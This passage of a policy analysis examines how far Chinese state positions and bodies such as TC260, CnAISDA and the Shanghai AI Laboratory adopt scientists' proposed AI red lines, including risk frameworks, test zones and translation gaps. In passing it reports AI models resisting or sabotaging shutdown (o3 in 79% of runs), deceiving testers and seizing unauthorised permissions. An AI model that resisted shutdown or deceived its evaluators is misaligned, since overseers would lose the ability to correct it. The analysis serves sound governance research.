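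Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders, and point to Xi's call for monitoring and emergency response at the April 2025 Politburo session. The session followed CnAISDA's launch, but TC260 had recommended emergency plans five months before that launch. The session is therefore better evidence that China's leaders found CnAISDA's concerns acceptable than that CnAISDA introduced them. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

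### Has the World AI Cooperation Organization replaced it?

Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that a planned world organisation in Shanghai would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the organisation's founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, and 29 countries became founding members, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

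Wang's signature is a much stronger tie to the state than any CnAISDA has, because he holds office and signed on behalf of the government. The World AI Cooperation Organization is an independent intergovernmental body. If it adopted a red line, China would find it hard to dismiss that as the opinion of academics.

So far, safety is only part of the organisation's purpose. The ministry's summary of the agreement mentions international cooperation, global governance and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but not testing models or setting limits on them. A month before the signing, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) emphasised development even more, and expected the organisation to help countries cooperate on innovation and achieve common prosperity.

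The World AI Cooperation Organization's membership is another reason to doubt that it could do CnAISDA's job. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Neither the United States nor Britain is among them, so China still needs another way to talk to their safety institutes.

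Two days after the signing, CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion on testing and safety standards, and the organisers still described CnAISDA as representing China. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), also from Xue's institute, reports more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao opened the meeting by warning of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking.

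The prediction had therefore not come true by July 2026. The new organisation has taken over the more prominent diplomatic role, in which governments make agreements, while CnAISDA has kept the technical contacts. This division could change once the organisation has a secretariat and a work programme.

### The red lines of the Shanghai AI Laboratory

The most developed Chinese red lines for AI are in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. They published the first version in July 2025 and the second in July 2026. The framework is separate from TC260's similarly named frameworks.

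*Towards AI-45° Law*, a paper from December 2024, had already paired red lines with "yellow lines" that work almost exactly like the early-warning thresholds IDAIS had asked for in Venice three months earlier. The resemblance suggests that ideas from the signed statements can quickly reach a Chinese laboratory's rules, though the paper also builds on existing policies at the US company Anthropic.

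A red line in the framework is an outcome that developers must not accept. The second version specifies red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Testers use the lines to put a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model with ordinary safeguards and monitoring.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger safeguards and has to control who uses the model and how.
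- **Red:** the developer suspends development, release or both.

A developer whose model lands in the red zone knows what to do next, although nobody outside the company can compel it to comply.

### One threshold, worked through

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion guide for models whose weights anyone can download. Under this framework, a model crosses a threshold when what it can do, who might misuse it and where it will run together create more danger than society can absorb.

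Suppose a new model can help someone fix mistakes in growing a dangerous pathogen. If the company offers the model only through its own website, testers can examine it with its safeguards on. The company can refuse suspicious requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. If firms that sell synthetic DNA also screen their orders, the remaining risk might put the model in the yellow zone.

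Now suppose the company wants to publish the weights. The testers have to assume that a well-equipped team will remove the safeguards and share the altered model with people who couldn't have done this themselves, so they measure the worst version such a team could make. The same model might now be in the red zone, in which case the company would have to suspend the release.

The assumption about safeguards is realistic. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training a model further on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods for making it "forget" dangerous knowledge. They consider it more reliable to keep hazardous material out of the training data, though a user could still supply it later.

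The guide's real example is GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let selected security partners test the model. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A yellow line can evidently delay a release, but Z.ai helped write the guide and also judged when its own model was ready.

The guide sets no numerical threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate pass mark for each factor, and the result can change as society's defences improve. This resembles Weng's proposed movable safety threshold for bottom-line thinking and has the same weakness. Two honest companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the line, so a foreign inspector would struggle to prove a breach.

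The guide also leaves loss of control out of its analysis of the risks that open release adds, because it found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. It promises to revisit the question if evidence appears. This choice is debatable because, if a model resisted shutdown, people would have more trouble stopping it with thousands of copies on computers that the developer couldn't reach.

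### What the tests found

Shanghai AI Lab's first evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. All the recent models it tested were in the green or yellow zones, so none had crossed a red line. The testers used software from the British safety institute, which makes their methods easier for foreign researchers to check.

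That result is from July 2025 and does not cover the models of late 2026. The newest version, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), appeared in February 2026 and focuses on five areas, which do not include biological and chemical risks or collusion. The researchers made the cyberattack scenarios more complex and tested newly released models for the risk that one model persuades another. They also studied how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested ways to reduce the risks.

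Concordia AI has more recent results from a separate platform that monitors models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control (*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*). In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. This threshold is not necessarily a red line in the Shanghai framework, but the trend makes the reassuring 2025 result look out of date.

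Concordia AI is an independent social enterprise, so its warnings carry no official authority. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to the state. Its work shows that a state-backed institution can publish red lines, test Chinese and foreign models against them and recommend suspending development, but not that regulators want to impose such a rule. The two organisations published each version of their framework about two months before TC260 issued a version of its own, and TC260 apparently left out the stopping point both times.

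## Do the state's positions match the scientists' red lines?

Chinese officials and standards bodies have named all five dangers on the list that scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, but they have banned almost none of them.

| Red line of March 2024 | Do official texts name the danger? | Do they ask developers to prevent it? | Ban in China | Proposed international ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
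| AI that copies or improves itself without human approval and help | Yes, in Frameworks 1.0 and 3.0 | Only through the general duty to keep AI under human control | None known | Only for weapons that also have four other features |
| AI that unduly increases its own power | Yes, in Frameworks 1.0 and 3.0 | In general terms | None known | None known |
| AI that helps people design weapons of mass destruction | Yes, most fully in Framework 2.0 | Yes, by keeping sensitive data out of training | On the weapons, not the AI ability | Existing treaties cover biological and chemical weapons, not the AI ability |
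| AI that carries out serious cyberattacks by itself | Yes, in Framework 3.0 | In general terms | On attacks by people, not the AI ability | None known |
| AI that deceives its designers or regulators about these abilities | Yes, in Framework 3.0 | In general terms | None known | None known |

"In general terms" means that voluntary guidance covers the wider class of risk. TC260's Framework 3.0 lists the risks, technical countermeasures for each class, and guidelines for companies that develop models.

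On power seeking, TC260's description is more precise than the scientists' red line, which relies on the word "unduly". TC260 describes a model that takes system permissions and outside resources without authorisation (不经授权). An inspector could check for this using the operator's record of the permissions it had granted. The description would make a good rule, but TC260 uses it only to explain a risk.

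Only the weapons row includes a specific request to developers, and that request covers less than the red line does. TC260 asks developers to remove dangerous material from the training data, whereas the scientists wanted to limit what the finished model can do. Sheehan and Singer note that Framework 2.0 also warns that extremists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval, in which a model consults outside documents as it answers. A developer could therefore clean its training data as TC260 advises and still release a model that crosses the scientists' line.

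Framework 2.0 also has safeguards that would help with several rows at once. Its appendix on trustworthy AI says people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which are close to Ambassador Zhang Jun's stop button. These measures limit the damage once a system misbehaves, while most of the Beijing red lines would apply earlier, when a developer finds that a model has the relevant ability.

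Nearly every "yes" in the table comes from TC260, whose guidance has the lowest rank of any Chinese text on AI. Xi warned of loss of control in his July 2026 speech but did not single out any of the five dangers. The state and the scientists therefore largely agree on what could go wrong, though the top leadership agrees only in general terms. The agreement does not extend to a ban on building systems that pose these dangers.

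### How officials have responded to the calls for red lines

The one known official reaction to the Beijing list was private and favourable. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from FAR.AI, reports that the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. This is weak evidence of policy, because FAR.AI helped to organise the event and does not name the officials or their ministries.

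China does not appear to have responded publicly to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, although an obscure remark could have gone unnoticed. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had two good opportunities to respond when he spoke about AI at the UN in the week of the call. In the Security Council he spoke of a "bottom line", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The next day he promoted an initiative on "AI Plus" cooperation, which China had proposed two days earlier to help other countries use AI throughout their economies. Neither published text mentions red lines.

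Governments ignore most open letters, so the silence does not amount to a refusal, but it is also no evidence that the Chinese signatories had their government's backing.

The closest the state came to a public reply was a year later, and it concerned a different demand. Over a weekend in September 2026, the heads of three US companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, called on AI companies to slow down frontier development. Amodei also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger US national security, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The following Monday, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that confrontation and vicious competition would only hinder global governance.

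Reporters asked again on the Tuesday, and also asked about the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. That is one of the five Beijing red lines, so Guo had a chance to name a prohibition. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, he repeated much of Xi's July speech, including the phrase 筑牢安全底线 ("build a firm safety bottom line"), and did not mention biological weapons, although China already belongs to the treaty that bans them.

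Guo did cite Framework 3.0, which "relevant Chinese authorities" had released the day before. The framework carries slightly more weight than its rank suggests because the Foreign Ministry presented it to foreign reporters as part of China's answer. He added that a few countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution on their own. That objection applies to three US executives but would be much weaker against a treaty open to everyone.

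### Is the bottom line already a red line?

Perhaps China has accepted the scientists' limits under another name. The argument would run as follows:

1. *Dixian* ("bottom line") can mean a limit that nobody may cross. The Foreign Ministry itself translated it as "red lines" in 2023.
2. Chinese leaders use the phrase beside the human control formula, so an AI that escaped human control would be below the line.
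3. The scientists' red lines describe ways in which AI could escape control or cause a catastrophe.
4. The official bottom line therefore already forbids what the scientists want to forbid.

The first two premises are sound. The third is mostly right, though a terrorist who uses an obedient model to design a weapon has not lost control of the model. TC260's clause on risks to human survival would cover that case.

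Wanting to avoid an outcome is different from forbidding the acts that could lead to it, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The Beijing list forbids a model that can design its own successor unaided, even if the laboratory's managers approve. Under the official phrase, the managers could reasonably reply that they are still in control because they can stop the project at any time.

All four questions have the same answer. The managers could not learn from the official phrase what they must not do or when to stop. The only consequence is TC260's "timely measures", whereas the scientists wanted countries' ability to sell in global markets to depend on IDAIS's global standards.

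The scientists' thresholds are vague too, so the gap between their red lines and the state's positions is narrower than the wording suggests. But the scientists named the conduct and proposed a penalty, and the official phrase does neither.

TC260 has issued three frameworks that list dangers, but the ban columns of the table are so far almost empty. This weakens another possible defense, that a short phrase in a speech leaves the details of a prohibition to lower-ranking documents, as happened with farmland.

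The nearest published version of this view comes from Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University, and they stop short of the conclusion. In the Chinese edition of their 2026 report, they recommend "bottom-line governance" (底线治理) for new AI dangers. Its first step is for countries to define intolerable risks together and draw clear red lines (红线) around them. They list three such risks:

- highly autonomous systems that escape control
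- autonomous weapons that misjudge a situation
- AI attacks on critical infrastructure, especially space systems, power grids and finance

In this scheme the bottom line is the aim and red lines are a way to achieve it, so a government that believes in the bottom line could adopt red lines without changing its language. But the Fudan researchers write about what countries should do, so they evidently don't think that countries have drawn the lines yet. They also warn, in a passage on military AI, that declaring a system to be under "human control" is not effective governance, and that somebody has to prove the control is credible and works in practice.

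### Do the scientists show where the state is heading?

A more hopeful argument accepts that the state has no red lines on these dangers yet, and takes the scientists' statements as an early sign of them:

1. Some of the signatories advise the state, and officials have heard their proposals in person.
2. They have kept their posts after signing, so the authorities at least tolerate what they signed.
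3. Official texts have gone on to name the same dangers.
4. The scientists' red lines therefore indicate future policy.

The state's positions have moved closer to the scientists' red lines. TC260 warned about self-copying and power seeking in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, and by September 2026 its framework also covered deception and autonomous cyberattacks. The match is even closer on registration, which the Beijing statement and Framework 1.0 both recommended for systems above some threshold.

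Chinese scholar Yao Xu and colleagues want academics and think tanks to "scout ahead" (先行探路) in unofficial dialogues like IDAIS, so that experts can find common ground before governments do. In the English edition, they also describe these talks as suitable for setting agendas. They don't claim that Beijing sends the scientists for this purpose.

Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, of a Marxism school in Chengdu, come closer to treating a scientists' statement as China's own. Their 2025 paper, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, lists the IDAIS statement from Shanghai among the initiatives that show China's sense of responsibility, alongside the Action Plan and Framework 2.0. Their summary of the statement mentions loss of control, alignment and human control, but leaves out the demand for verifiable red lines. If officials borrow from the scientists in the same way, they will adopt the scientists' account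 of the risks but not their red lines.

Among foreign organisations, MIRI is the most optimistic. Its memo lists statements by Xi, the premier, TC260, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan together as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. The list is useful for showing US readers that the subject is open to discussion in China. But quoting professors alongside the president makes the professors seem to speak for the state, which is what the argument has to prove.

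Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment are more cautious, calling the creation of CnAISDA a pivotal moment for China's governance of the most advanced AI but adding that the association faces substantial challenges at home. On this view, the scientists have gained a channel to the state, but it is too early to tell how much influence it will give them.

The second premise is true but proves little. The authorities may tolerate a statement because they agree with it, because it makes China look responsible, or because it has no effect on anyone. The Global Call, which Yao and Xue signed, is a useful test. The government could easily have welcomed it at the UN that week if it had wanted to adopt their position, but it did not.

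The third premise has a different weakness. TC260 and the scientists may have learned of the dangers from the same foreign research. TC260 attributes its examples of models that resist shutdown to industry reports, and the Fudan researchers cite tests of US models, including one in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. If the committee read about such results, it would have added deception to its list without Andrew Yao's help. The match on registration could also have come from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required US developers to report very large training runs.

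Ideas more distinctive of the scientists can help show whether they influenced the state directly or whether both drew on a common source. The scientists wanted developers to prove that a model is safe, governments and companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and national rules to be audited internationally. No Chinese official text is known to have adopted any of these proposals. This favours a common source, though an adviser may influence policy without leaving a trace in published texts.

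A weaker version of the argument holds. The scientists' concerns have been a fairly good guide to what TC260 would worry about within two or three years, but a poor guide to what the state would forbid. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, expects stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. If such rules required developers to withhold models with a particular ability, they would be the first real evidence for the stronger version.

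### Does the state want to keep its discretion?

The third explanation is that China avoids red lines because they would tie its hands:

1. A bottom line leaves the government free to decide when a risk has become too great. A red line settles this in advance, and an international one gives other countries a say.
2. China wants that freedom, because it expects AI to drive its economy and is unsure how the technology will develop.
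3. China also fears that other countries would use safety rules to limit its development.
4. It therefore prefers to promise a safe outcome and keep control of the thresholds.

There is good evidence for the second premise, and much of it comes from Chinese scholars who approve of the policy. Liu and Xu quote another scholar as saying that, on the disputed subjects of data flows and algorithmic transparency, China prefers measures that vary by category to blanket bans (一刀切禁令), so that the technology has room to develop. Yao Xu and colleagues write that both China and the United States tend to avoid early legislation that might restrict their own innovation. Sheehan and Singer, who are outside observers, similarly think China currently gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

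The best evidence for the third premise is in Framework 3.0, where TC260 treats losing access to foreign chips as a safety problem. Its list of inherent safety risks includes certain countries' use of export controls and other unilateral measures to cut off the AI supply chain. The same chapter also covers models that deceive their testers.

This makes the scientists' enforcement plans especially awkward. The limits on market access that IDAIS proposed again in Venice would depend on agreed global standards, so they would not be unilateral. But a government that already considers itself a victim of trade restrictions has reason to distrust a treaty that would create more.

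China's diplomats defend the same principle on related subjects. In a statement to the UN on cybersecurity, China (2025) called it unacceptable to set rules for others unilaterally and said the principle of consensus has no exceptions. The CAC's July 2026 initiative on AI agents has a section on respecting diverse models of governance, which Johanna Costigan of DigiChina sees as part of an appeal to countries outside the West. If each country may choose its own model of governance, it can presumably also choose its own thresholds.

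One objection is that China does not refuse on principle to give up discretion, since it has accepted prohibitions before. It lets foreign inspectors into its chemical plants, agreed with the United States on human control over nuclear launch decisions, and proposed a ban on one class of autonomous weapon.

The argument's second premise therefore needs to be narrower. China may accept bans that apply to everyone and leave its industry alone, but resist other bans. It gave up little in the weapons and nuclear cases, because it had few reasons to want what it renounced. The chemical treaty requires more, but inspectors check that factories are not making weapons, and the factories can still sell their products. A red line on an AI ability could ban the product itself. Xi calls AI a new engine of growth for the world economy, and a ban on models that can improve themselves might apply to the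 most valuable systems a company could build.

Some Chinese scholars also disagree with the idea that sovereignty requires national discretion over everything. Yao Xu and colleagues want red lines that nobody may cross where human survival and strategic stability are at stake, but flexible national rules for innovation, employment and privacy. They describe the consensus rule as an obstacle in the talks on autonomous weapons, because it lets a few countries block everyone else. Liu and Xu strongly praise Chinese policy but complain that international AI rules are too soft and weakly enforced.

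Either side could also cite their article's statement that China favours "common but differentiated" responsibilities, a principle best known from climate talks, under which more capable countries do more. For frontier AI, this should put the heaviest duties on the United States and China. But Costigan notes that Beijing still counts China as part of the developing world, so it could also use the principle to ask for lighter duties.

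Another problem with the argument is that it isn't specific to China. Any government with a large AI industry would like to keep its discretion, and the Fudan researchers put the United States in the same group as China. That wish can explain why the two countries have so few bans on AI, but not why Chinese officials say "bottom line", a phrase they learned from Party planning long before they had to think about AI treaties.

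Even so, this explanation fits the table best. It accounts for why official texts describe dangers frankly but don't say at what point anyone must stop. It also fits the one public exchange in which a Chinese official had to respond to specific fears. In that exchange, Guo offered a bottom line and a voluntary framework, and said he preferred rules that all countries make together. The explanation is still an inference from behaviour, because no Chinese official is known to have given these reasons for avoiding red lines on AI.

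### How English versions mislead in both directions

Foreign readers often judge China's position from English texts, and translators can make it look firmer or weaker than it is in Chinese.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Published English | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 筑牢安全底线 (Xi, July 2026) | build a firm safety bottom line | "strengthen the line of security" | Xi did not mention a bottom line |
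| 筑牢安全底线 (Guo, September 2026) | build a firm safety bottom line | "holding on to the bottom line of security" | China had become firmer since July |
| 散播各种威胁叙事 (Guo, September 2026) | spreading threat narratives of all kinds | "Fear-mongering" | China dismisses fears about AI |
| 底线治理 (Fudan, July 2026) | bottom-line governance | "baseline governance" | The proposal is unrelated to the official bottom line |
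| 系统性失控 (Fudan, July 2026) | systemic loss of control | "systemic failures" | The proposed red line is about breakdowns |

The first two rows have the same Chinese wording but different English translations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the July translation, and the September one is from Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). An analyst who compared only the English could mistake the difference for a change of policy.

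"Fear-mongering" may have done more damage, because it suggests that Beijing was mocking people who worry about AI. Sputnik's Chinese service reported the question Guo was answering, which quoted the claim that China's strength in AI could threaten US national security. In that context, "threat narratives" most naturally refers to portrayals of China as a threat, though the phrase is broad enough to include warnings about the technology. The next day he said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control, so he probably didn't think the danger was imaginary.

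Other English versions make China look more forthcoming. In Xinhua's English report of Guo's second answer, a reporter asks how China assesses the risks of AI, with no mention of biological weapons, so Guo's general reply seems to fit the question. In Chinese, it is clear that he was asked a specific question about a catastrophic risk and did not answer it. The 2023 translation that turned Xi's bottom lines into "red lines" has a similar effect, as does CnAISDA's promise of warning "thresholds", which exists only in English.

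The English translation of the Fudan report is especially unfortunate because the report contains some of the clearest support for red lines by researchers at a Chinese state university. The translation keeps the term "red lines" but omits both the link to the official bottom line and the explicit reference to loss of control. A US official looking for signs that Chinese experts share the worries of the IDAIS scientists could read the translated sentence and not recognize it as one.
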